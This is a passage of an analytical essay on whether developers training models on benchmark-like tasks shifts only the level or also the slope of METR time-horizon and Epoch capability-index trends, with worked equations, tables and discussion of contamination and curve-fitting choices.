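# Does training toward benchmarks raise the level or the slope of AI capability trends?

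## How progress is plotted and what it means to train toward a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Researchers plot the results against the models' release dates, and forecasters extend the trend line to estimate when AI systems will do long pieces of work without help. Meanwhile, the companies that build the models train them on practice tasks, many of which resemble benchmark tasks. That training can raise a model's score above what the model would achieve on other work. If it inflates scores equally for every generation of models, the trend line is too high but has the right slope. If the inflation grows with each generation, the slope is also too steep, and forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

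Suppose a company releases a model every six months. Its first model can handle one-hour tasks in ordinary work, and each later model can handle tasks twice as long as the one before. In the fixed case, training on benchmark-like tasks doubles every model's benchmark figure. In the growing case, it doubles the first model's figure, quadruples the second's, and adds another doubling with each later release.

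| Month | Ordinary work | Benchmark, fixed boost | Benchmark, growing boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 6 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 12 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| 18 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 128 hours |

The benchmark columns have the same value for the first model. After that, the fixed column doubles every six months, as fast as ordinary work, and stays one release ahead of it. The growing column doubles every three months. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, the fixed boost shifts a straight line upward and the growing boost makes it steeper. The *level* of a trend line is its height at a given date. The *slope* is its growth rate, which for task lengths means doublings per year. In the example, the slope is two for ordinary work and four in the growing column.

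### From human working times to a time horizon

The best-known line of this sort comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. The line plots each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled humans' working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, computed it from 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person seconds. A mid-length task takes 56 minutes and involves writing a program that converts data files from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster.

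To measure how long the tasks take humans, METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them, and took the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explains that a few people take far longer than the rest and would dominate an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves. The people hired had little background on any given task, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends reading "two hours" as the time a new hire or freelancer would need.

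Each model then attempts the same tasks, about eight times per task in the original study. METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. When a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. For the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

A logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, turns these passes and fails into one number per model:

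$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task, $t$ is the task's human time, and $h$ and $\beta$ are parameters fitted to each model. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With $\beta = 1$ and natural logarithms, the odds of success are $h/t$. A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, a third at four-hour tasks and four fifths at half-hour tasks. Real models come close to this, as Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

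The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The slope gives the doubling time of the frontier horizon. Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240) for models from GPT-2 in 2019 (a horizon of two seconds) to o3 in 2025 (110 minutes).

*How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, suggested that the choice of curve might create the exponential trend, because a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model reproduces the trend from each model's overall accuracy alone. A METR employee replied that even a crude straight-line fit yields the same trend. According to the reply, the trend is exponential because the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while the models' raw scores improve at a roughly steady rate. The reply seems right, and the post's author came to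 think that the logistic fit matters little. Another reader noted that Claude Opus 4.5 passed about 75% of the suite and GPT-5 about 70%, yet their time horizons differed by a factor of two. With tasks spaced this way, training that wins a model a handful of extra tasks at that part of the scale looks like a doubling of its horizon.

### The published doubling times

METR has since published several doubling times, which cover different spans of models and different tasks. In January 2026 it released revised estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, based on 228 tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original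 suite, along with more open-ended ones.

| Published | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 207 days (about 7 months) | 1.8 | Models from 2019 to early 2025, 170 tasks |
| January 2026 | 196 days | 1.9 | Models since 2019, 228 tasks; older estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
| January 2026 | 131 days | 2.8 | Models since 2023, 228 tasks |
| January 2026 | 89 days | 4.1 | Models since 2024, 228 tasks |
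| November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 3.3 | Suite extended with much longer and more open-ended tasks |

The January figures use the same data and differ only in their starting date. The doubling time shortens as the start moves later, so the points bend upward from a straight line. How sharply they bend is uncertain. METR gave an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure but none for the 89-day one. Part of the apparent speed-up also comes from the new tasks, since the old suite gives doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same two periods. In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected the horizons.

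METR's researchers trust the slope of the trend more than the estimate for any one model. Their first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate for the next Opus model, about 14.5 hours, was even less certain. In Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

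The slope survives these errors because they tend to shift every model's horizon together. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a good deal in how hard they are for models, and a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises all the horizons at once. In a note for METR nine months after the paper, Thomas Kwa named the two numbers he thought most important to get right. They were the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, and the date at which a straight extrapolation reaches a one-month horizon, which he put at 2030. An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports him on the slope. It varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times, by contrast, could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

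Multiplying all horizons by the same factor, as a fixed boost from training would, doesn't change the slope, but an error that grows over time does. Kwa reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that most of the long tasks have no measured human time, so consistently misjudging their length would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. In the January suite, METR had measured times for 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A training boost that grew with each model generation would also distort the slope. Reanalysing the human times couldn't reveal this boost, because it would affect the models' passes and fails.

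### Indices that combine many benchmarks

This debate uses two kinds of trend line, time horizons and index scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Unlike hours, ECI points are not a natural unit, so it is meaningless to say that the ECI has doubled. Analysts instead compare its slope, in points per year, across periods.

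Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps an internal version of the index (AECI), which METR used when it examined the company's data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, though the estimate is very uncertain. It also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

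In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems), thezvi grants that someone looking only at publicly released models can make a case that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. thezvi argues that this case fails when the plot includes the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models.

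Averaging over many benchmarks protects against a quirk of any one of them, but much less against a weakness they share. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures, including the ECI, at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It also notes that automatically checkable tasks are natural targets for reinforcement learning, so the speed-up may be less general than it appears from the headline numbers.

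### Any task with an automatic grader can become training material

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by reward. An RL environment consists of a task and an automatic grader. The model attempts the task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the steps that led to reward become more frequent. METR's tasks suit this procedure because they are self-contained, have precise instructions, and can be graded by a program. For the data-conversion task, a developer could write a new pair of file formats, keep the correct output hidden, and reward the model for any program that reproduces it. Making hundreds of variants would take little more work than making one.

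Kwa argues in a note for METR that any gradable task can become a training environment, and that companies train on such environments extensively. A benchmark that doesn't overstate real-world ability at all would therefore have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which he says is hard to achieve. The cost of realistic tasks supports his view. Lee estimates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, if it could find anyone willing.

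METR chose its tasks for reasons that increase the overlap. Rein lists three in the AXRP interview: software, cybersecurity and AI research matter most for the risks METR studies, developers concentrate on these fields, and results there are easy to verify. The last two are also reasons to train on such tasks. Rein considers it a legitimate objection that METR's figures therefore overstate what AI can do in other fields. He answers that if the developers' methods are general, they should be fairly easy to apply to other kinds of work later. That depends on carry-over, the improvement a model shows on tasks unlike those it trained on, and he treats the extent of carry-over as an open question. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own admission that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and removes the need for value judgements, and he concludes that the benchmark provides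 almost no information about the replacement of human workers.

So Kwa believes that gradable tasks tend to overstate ability and that the slope is the number to trust. Both can be true if the overstatement, measured in doublings, stays about the same from one generation of models to the next. This is a fairly safe assumption for the long-run slope, because most of that trend predates heavy training on RL environments. It is less safe for the 89-day figure, which uses only models released since 2024, when such training took off.

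### Leaks, score-seeking and wanted skills

*Targeting* here means training on environments that resemble a benchmark's tasks, whether or not raising the score is the aim. The *targeting boost* is the number of doublings that targeting adds to a model's measured horizon relative to its horizon on a stated set of comparison tasks. The comparison must be stated because the boost depends on it. Suppose a model has an eight-hour horizon on the benchmark, eight hours on newly written tasks of the same kind, and two hours on ordinary office programming. The boost is zero relative to the new tasks. The gap between the benchmark and office programming is two doublings, but only the part caused by targeting counts toward the boost. The rest may come from vague instructions or missing context, which would make the work harder for any model.

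Leaked answers are a separate problem. If a benchmark's tasks and solutions get into the training data, a model can pass by recalling the answers. The gain is limited to those tasks, so testing the model on new tasks of the same kind reveals it. METR's precautions include keeping tasks private and running open models only through providers that retain no data.

A developer can target a benchmark without seeing its answers, as long as it knows what kinds of tasks the benchmark contains. *How to game the METR plot* describes how a company could do this deliberately. During 2025 the leading models' time horizons moved through the range from one to four hours, where METR's suite had just 14 tasks. The tasks' topics are public, and most tasks in that range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A company could generate similar exercises or buy them from data vendors, and passing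 one or two more tasks would noticeably raise its model's horizon.

Yet the post does not accuse any company of doing this, and says that the companies probably have other incentives and may inflate the measurement inadvertently. It notes that OpenAI has said it targets these capabilities in its Codex models, which write software. A company that sells a programming assistant has good reason to train on programming tasks.

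Training for a benchmark score and training for the skill can look identical on a trend line. The same environments and rewards change a model in the same way whatever the company intended, and the plot shows only passes and fails. So proof that a company never looked at METR's chart would not show whether its training had raised the level or the slope. A commercial motive does not guarantee that the skill is broad either. Customers may want the narrow, checkable kind of programming that benchmarks contain. The gain would then be real for them but still misleading about how long an agent could work alone on a messier project.

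## The arithmetic of a fixed boost and a growing one

### Level and slope in one equation

Let $H(t)$ be the measured horizon of the frontier model at date $t$, and $H^*(t)$ the horizon the same model would have if targeting had given it no boost. The targeting boost $b(t)$ is the gap between the two, in doublings:

$$\log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H^*(t) + b(t)$$

Suppose the true horizon grows by $s$ doublings a year, so that $\log_2 H^*(t) = a + st$, where $a$ sets the starting height. If the boost is a fixed $B$ doublings, the measured line is

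$$\log_2 H(t) = (a + B) + st$$

This line runs parallel to the true one, $B$ doublings above it. A forecaster who reads a date off it will get one that is $B/s$ years too early. With a boost of two doublings on a trend of three a year, the error is eight months, whether the forecast is for one year ahead or ten.

Now let the boost grow by $g$ doublings a year, so that $b(t) = B + gt$:

$$\log_2 H(t) = (a + B) + (s + g)t$$

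The slope is now $s + g$, so the measured doubling time of $12/(s+g)$ months is too short, and the forecast error grows the further ahead one forecasts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the preprint of METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared errors in level and slope for OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At the past rate, models would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

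The plot shows only the sum $s + g$. METR's 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 is 4.1 doublings a year. If the boost grew by half a doubling a year over that period, the true doubling time was 101 days. If it grew by one doubling a year, the true doubling time was 118 days, and if it grew by two, 174 days. For comparison, the switch to new tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) alone raised the slope since 2023 from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8.

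The series since 2019 has a slope of 1.9 doublings a year, so $g$ would have to be about 2.2 for a growing boost to explain the whole speed-up since 2024. After two years the boost would have grown by four and a half doublings, a factor of 22. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, has a measured horizon of 12 hours in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If the boost was zero in early 2024, the model's true horizon would then be about half an hour. A gap that large should be easy to find on other tasks. If the growing boost explained only a quarter of the speed-up, the gap after two years would be about one doubling and much harder to find.

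Measuring $g$ takes at least two comparisons, because testing one model on the benchmark and on other work gives $b$ at a single date and so describes only the level. In a note for METR, Kwa puts the usual error on one horizon at a factor of about two in each direction. If the errors were independent, comparing the gaps for two models released two years apart would estimate $g$ only to within about one doubling a year either way. The errors are partly shared between models, so real comparisons should be somewhat more precise.

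Knowing that RL training caused the speed-up would not be enough to separate $s$ from $g$. Suppose such training adds $r$ doublings a year to the benchmark horizon, and a share $c$ of that gain carries over to other work. The carried-over part, $cr$, is real progress and belongs in $s$, while the remainder, $(1-c)r$, belongs in $g$. With $r = 2$ and $c = 0.75$, RL training would speed up true progress by 1.5 doublings a year and inflate the measured slope by a further 0.5 doublings a year.

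### A boost that grows and then levels off

A boost may stop growing when companies stop expanding the training that produces it. If it grows by $g$ a year until date $t_1$ and then stays constant, the measured slope is $s + g$ before $t_1$ and $s$ afterwards. Measured progress would slow at $t_1$, even though progress on other work continued at the same pace.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that the faster growth since 2024 may come from training models with RL to act over many steps. This could be a one-time gain from easy improvements, in which case growth will slow once developers have used them up. They nonetheless think this training is more likely to raise the growth rate above the 2019–2024 trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when RL accounts for a large part of spending on computing power. Both arguments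 are about the measured horizon as a whole, so they apply to real gains from RL as well as to any boost.

An example shows how the boost's growth depends on RL's share of compute. Suppose that every tenfold increase in RL compute adds one doubling of boost, that total training compute triples each year, and that RL starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold a year. RL's share would be 3% after one year, 11% after two and 37% after three. It would reach 100% during the fourth year, and from then on RL compute could grow no faster than the total. The boost would then grow by about half a doubling a year instead of a whole one. The extra slope would therefore shrink, but it would reach zero only if total compute stopped growing.

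### A jump inside the fitted period

A fixed boost leaves the slope unchanged only if every model in the fit has it. If companies began targeting benchmarks partway through the period, only the later models have it, and an ordinary straight-line fit will be steeper than it would have been without the boost.

The size of the tilt follows from the least-squares formula. Take a window of $T$ years in which models arrive at an even rate, and let the boost jump from 0 to $B$ doublings once a fraction $p$ of the window has passed. Least squares is linear in the data, so the fitted slope equals $s$ plus the slope of a line fitted to the jump alone. That slope is the covariance of $t$ and $b$ divided by the variance of $t$. The average of $t$ is $T/2$, its variance is $T^2/12$, and the average of $b$ is $B(1-p)$. The covariance is therefore

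$$\frac{1}{T}\int_{pT}^{T} B\,t\,dt \;-\; \frac{T}{2}\,B(1-p) \;=\; \frac{BT(1-p^2)}{2} - \frac{BT(1-p)}{2} \;=\; \frac{BT\,p(1-p)}{2}$$

Dividing by $T^2/12$ gives the error in the slope:

$$\Delta s = \frac{6B\,p(1-p)}{T}$$

A one-doubling jump in the middle of a two-year window ($B = 1$, $T = 2$, $p = 0.5$) produces an error of 0.75 doublings a year. A true rate of 3 doublings a year, or one every 4 months, is then measured as 3.75 a year, or one every 3.2 months. With only a few models, the exact error depends on their dates. For six models spaced evenly from the start of the window to its end, it is 0.64 doublings a year.

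The error eventually fades as new models lengthen the window, because the jump then falls relatively closer to the start. If the jump comes $\tau$ years after the start, the error is $6B\tau(T-\tau)/T^3$. It peaks when the data after the jump span half as long as the data before it, and in long windows it shrinks roughly as $1/T^2$. The table uses the same example, with a true doubling time of 4 months and a one-doubling jump one year into the fit.

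| Length of fitted window | Time since the jump | Error in slope (doublings a year) | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0 | 4.0 months |
| 1.5 years | 6 months | 0.89 | 3.1 months |
| 2 years | 1 year | 0.75 | 3.2 months |
| 3 years | 2 years | 0.44 | 3.5 months |
| 4 years | 3 years | 0.28 | 3.7 months |
| 6 years | 5 years | 0.14 | 3.8 months |

The error in the fitted slope is largest six months after the jump, when people are most likely to be discussing a new trend. If an analyst refits using only the latest two years of data, the error disappears once the jump is more than two years old.

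The jump would probably not be visible in the data points for some time. In the two-year example, it leaves the points a root-mean-square distance of only a quarter of a doubling from the best straight line. That is about 19% in horizon, far less than the factor of two by which a single estimate can be wrong.

*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, tested METR's series for a change of slope by comparing a single straight line with a two-segment line. It used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-segment line did better, and the author reached the same conclusion after repeatedly dropping a random fifth of the points. A commenter doubted that the date of the change was stable. In resampled data, the middle half of the estimated dates fell between February and May 2024, but the 5th percentile was at the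 start of 2023. This is fair evidence that something changed in 2024, but much weaker evidence of a lasting change in slope, because the post didn't test a line that jumps once and keeps its old slope.

However, a one-doubling jump would explain only a third of the difference between METR's slopes. The slope since 2024 is about 2.2 doublings a year steeper than that of the full series, and a one-doubling jump in the middle of the window adds 0.75 doublings a year. Explaining the whole difference would take a jump of three doublings, so targeting would have had to suddenly multiply horizons by eight.

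Kwa and colleagues ran into the problem of short windows before they published. They began with only two sets of tasks, HCAST (software tasks lasting from a minute to about 30 hours) and RE-Bench (eight-hour problems in machine-learning research). On these tasks, the doubling time was about six months for models from 2023 to 2025 and about three months for models from 2024 alone. They judged that no extrapolation from such data would be robust, so they wrote 66 very short tasks, known as SWAA, to measure models back to 2019.

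### From success rates to doublings

So far the boost has been a number of doublings. Training acts on a model's chance of solving tasks, and METR's curve converts those chances into a horizon. In that curve, the log-odds of success on a task of length $t$ are $\beta \ln(h/t)$, where $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ the steepness. If targeting adds the same amount $c$ to the log-odds on every task, then

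$$\beta \ln\frac{h}{t} + c = \beta \ln\frac{h\,e^{c/\beta}}{t}$$

The boost multiplies the horizon by $e^{c/\beta}$, which is $c/(\beta \ln 2)$ doublings. With $\beta = 1$, doubling the odds of success on every task doubles the horizon. If every generation of models has the same $c$ and $\beta$, the boost is fixed and changes only the level of the trend.

The condition on $\beta$ matters because a flatter curve (a lower $\beta$) turns the same gain in odds into more doublings. The ratio of a model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon equals $4^{1/\beta}$, so ratios of four to six, the range in METR's original paper, correspond to a $\beta$ between 1 and 0.77. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimates imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, which gives a $\beta$ of about 0.6. At that value, doubling the odds of success on every task multiplies the horizon by 3.2. If $\beta$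 falls from one generation of models to the next, the same gain in odds adds more doublings each time.

The fall may not be real, though. METR tested how well various curves predicted a model's results on task families left out of the fit, and a curve with a single $\beta$ for all models did best. One cause of the shallow slopes is that strong models occasionally fail trivial tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so including them flattens the fit. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the fitted curve became steeper and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Targeting that reduced careless errors on short tasks could thus lower a model's measured 50% horizon while making the model better.

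A more basic difficulty is that METR's curve treats each doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for a model. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

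A boost that is constant in ability may therefore vary in doublings. While models are crossing the flat stretch, a small gain in ability corresponds to a large increase in human time, so the boost in doublings grows. It shrinks again once they are past it. Current models passed that stretch some time ago, but there might be another at longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relation isn't guaranteed to be straight beyond the current range of up to 30 hours.

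Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons behave more like a scale of ability than their own re-estimated horizons do. When they rescaled their ability scores to METR's units, the two series matched almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), so equal gains in ability appear as nearly equal shifts on METR's published plot. The fit that produces the horizons does not use release dates, so it cannot build an exponential trend over time into them. They call the exponential growth entirely empirical and do not dispute it.

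### When targeting solves a share of the tasks

An equal gain on every task is a mild form of targeting. Practice may instead make a model reliable on the kinds of task it covers, whatever their length, and do nothing for the rest. Let $w$ be the share of tasks that the model solves for this reason, at any length, and let $q$ be its true success rate on tasks of a given length. If the covered tasks are otherwise typical, the measured success rate is

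$$p = w + (1-w)\,q$$

Test designers use the same formula for multiple-choice exams, with $w$ as the chance of guessing correctly. Kwa and colleagues left out such a term because it matters only for the shortest tasks, some of which are multiple-choice, and so affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The measured rate crosses 50% where the true rate is

$$q = \frac{0.5 - w}{1 - w}$$

That rate is below one half, so the crossing is at tasks longer than the true horizon. Putting this $q$ into METR's curve shows that the horizon is inflated by a factor of $(1-2w)^{-1/\beta}$. The table gives the inflation for $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the latter implied by METR's figures for Opus 4.6.

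| Share of tasks solved by targeting ($w$) | True success rate at the measured horizon | Inflation, $\beta = 1$ | Inflation, $\beta = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 1.25× (0.3 doublings) | 1.4× (0.5 doublings) |
| 0.2 | 38% | 1.7× (0.7 doublings) | 2.3× (1.2 doublings) |
| 0.3 | 29% | 2.5× (1.3 doublings) | 4.6× (2.2 doublings) |
| 0.4 | 17% | 5× (2.3 doublings) | 15× (3.9 doublings) |

The boost is fixed if $w$ and $\beta$ are constant. A steadily rising $w$ inflates the horizon faster and faster. With $\beta = 1$, covering the first tenth of the tasks adds 0.3 doublings to the horizon, the second 0.4, the third 0.6 and the fourth a full doubling. If companies extended their coverage by a tenth of the tasks each year, $g$ would triple within four years, and the plot would bend upward with no change in true progress. At $w = 0.5$ the formula no longer gives a finite 50% horizon, because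 the model passes at least half the tasks at every length.

This kind of targeting would be visible in the raw results, because the success rate could not fall below $w$ however long the tasks were. METR's curve approaches zero for long tasks, so if $w$ were high, the curve would also fit poorly there, provided the suite had enough long tasks to show it.

### The critique of the 1-to-4-hour range

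*How to game the METR plot* raised concerns about the 14 tasks between one and four hours long, whose topics are public. These tasks span two doublings, or seven tasks per doubling. With the steepness of the curve held fixed, each extra task that a company's model passes therefore adds a seventh of a doubling, or 10%, to its horizon, and two extra tasks add 22%. This agrees with the twofold difference between the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose overall scores were only eight or nine tasks apart in a suite of 170. One or two lucky passes therefore matter, but their effect is small next to the statistical error. The effect is larger at the far edge of the suite, where few tasks constrain the curve.

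Suppose a company trains its model to pass all 14 tasks. With $\beta = 1$, a model with a true horizon of one hour already passes about a third of them. Passing the other nine or so adds 1.3 doublings, which raises the measured horizon to two and a half hours. A later model with a true horizon of four hours already passes two thirds of the tasks, so the same training adds 0.7 doublings. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, it adds 0.2. Training on a fixed range of task lengths therefore gives a shrinking boost, and after the first jump the measured trend is flatter than the true one. To keep the boost constant, the company has to keep producing environments for longer tasks as its models improve, and to make the boost grow, it also has to widen its coverage.

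The critique is therefore strongest on task topics, because companies keep extending their training in cybersecurity and machine-learning engineering. If the skills carry over to longer tasks on the same topics, the range of task lengths that training covers rises as the models improve.

*How to game the METR plot* also describes a case where too little training may have lowered a model's measured horizon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. That longer range held only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on them for safety reasons. If this guess is right, later training on such tasks would have made the measured horizon jump without any general improvement.

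The same six failures are evidence against a large $w$ in early 2025. If targeting had enabled a model to solve 30% of tasks at every length, the model would fail all six only about one time in eight. At 40%, it would do so about one time in twenty. These odds are rough because the tasks resemble one another, but they suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't have a high minimum success rate on long tasks.

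### Public problems and public solutions

Leaked answers fit the same formula, since a model that has memorised a solution can pass the task whatever its length. Witkin tried to count the tasks at risk using METR's ratings of how exposed each family of HCAST tasks was to contamination. He could match 35 of the 46 families in the original time-horizon study to these ratings. Eleven families consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten had public problems but no public solutions. He concludes that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks carry some contamination risk. He also concludes that memorised answers would have raised success on some tasks and not on others, so there is no way to tell real growth from recall.

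His count gives an upper limit for $w$. If a model had memorised every solution in the eleven families, $w$ would be 11/35, or 0.31, and with $\beta = 1$ its horizon would be inflated 2.7 times, or 1.4 doublings. Adding the ten families with public problems would raise $w$ to 0.6, and there would be no finite horizon. The models evidently didn't know all those answers, because they still failed most of the longest tasks. Not all of them had memorised the eleven families either. Kwa and colleagues found that the first GPT-4 passed 23% of all HCAST tasks and Claude 3 Opus 25%, less than the share with public solutions.

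Early success rates were low enough that the boost could have grown over time. If $w$ had risen from zero for GPT-4 to 0.31 for the newest models, leaks would have added 1.4 doublings in between, or 2.4 with $\beta = 0.6$. This growth is limited because a fixed suite contains a fixed number of published solutions. The boost from this sort of contamination therefore levels off, so Witkin's count is better evidence for an error in the level than for a lasting error in the slope.

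METR later checked the effect of public tasks directly. In the January 2026 suite, problems and solutions are publicly available for 28 of 157 HCAST tasks, 1 of 66 SWAA tasks and all 5 RE-Bench tasks, 15% of the total. This seems to count only METR's own public listing, whereas the contamination ratings also cover material that others had published. If targeting enabled a model to solve all the listed tasks, and they were spread evenly across task lengths, its horizon would be inflated by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. When METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks, most models' 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, some up and some down, so the listed tasks gave those models little or no boost.

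Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, or 0.7 doublings. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR notes that Opus 4.6 does well on optimisation problems in general, and suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

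That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out targeting. Optimisation problems come with a built-in score, which makes them natural RL environments, and a company can train on hundreds of them without using RE-Bench. Removing public tasks can't reveal this either, because practice on similar problems would also help with private tasks. A boost to only the newest model changes the slope more than the same boost to a model in the middle of the series. With six evenly spaced models over two years, an extra 0.7 doublings on the last one adds about a quarter of a doubling a year to the fitted slope.

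### Changing the shape of the curve

The exponential trend also appears with other curve shapes. In a reply to *How to game the METR plot*, the METR employee showed this with a straight-line fit, though some of the fits were very bad and left huge error bars. Another reader had redone the plot without assuming any overall shape. For each length on a fine grid, they estimated a model's success rate from tasks of similar length, then kept every length at which the data could not exclude a rate of 50%. The intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, but the trend was similar. The post's author called the match between the tasks' topics and the companies' priorities a riskier problem than the choice of curve.

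Fitting a different curve to the same passes and failures doesn't remove the boost, because the boost is already in those results. A trend that holds up under every choice of curve may still have a slope of $s + g$, the underlying slope plus the growth of the boost.

The choice of curve, however, can add its own growing error. METR tried about a dozen alternatives, including curves that allow for a small chance of failure on trivial tasks and methods that assume no particular formula. Reasonable choices lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and generally changed earlier models less. A 35% cut to the newest model, shrinking to zero for models two years older, would lower the slope by about 0.3 doublings a year. METR's March 2026 correction had the same pattern, cutting recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. Analysts who find a growing gap between the benchmark and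 other work would have to rule out this error before attributing the gap to training.

### What each case predicts

A fixed boost and a growing one look alike on a plot of a few models. Researchers can tell them apart when later models arrive or when they test several generations on comparison tasks. In the table, the gap is the difference in doublings between a model's benchmark horizon and its horizon on the comparison tasks, excluding any constant difference that has other causes.

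| Case | Measured slope | Gap across model generations | What later data would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real acceleration, no boost | The true slope, which has risen | None | Comparison tasks speed up as well |
| Fixed boost in every model | $s$ | The same for all models | No change in slope |
| Fixed boost that begins inside the fitted period | $s + 6Bp(1-p)/T$ | None before the jump, $B$ after it | The fitted slope drifts back to $s$ |
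| Boost that grows by $g$ a year | $s + g$ | Widens by $g$ a year | The line stays steep and the gap keeps widening |
| Boost that grows and then levels off | $s + g$, later $s$ | Widens, then stays constant | The benchmark trend slows while comparison tasks keep their pace |
| Targeting of a fixed band of task lengths | Above $s$ at first, then below it | Opens suddenly, then shrinks | Models outgrow the band and the boost disappears |
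| Rising share of tasks solved at any length | Above $s$ and increasing | Widens faster each year | Success on the longest benchmark tasks stops falling towards zero |

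## Curves fitted to published scores

Published scores and release dates are enough to check whether a trend has steepened. Epoch AI ran this check on four measures in the April 2026 study that linked the acceleration to reasoning models. These models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them heavily with RL.

### Eight curves for four measures

One of the four measures was the ECI, which Epoch extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. Another was METR's 50% time horizon from the January 2026 release, on a logarithmic scale. Epoch built the other two. One is a mathematics index that combines results on competition and research-level problems. The other uses WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model writes code to solve unusual machine-learning problems and is scored on the accuracy of the resulting classifier.

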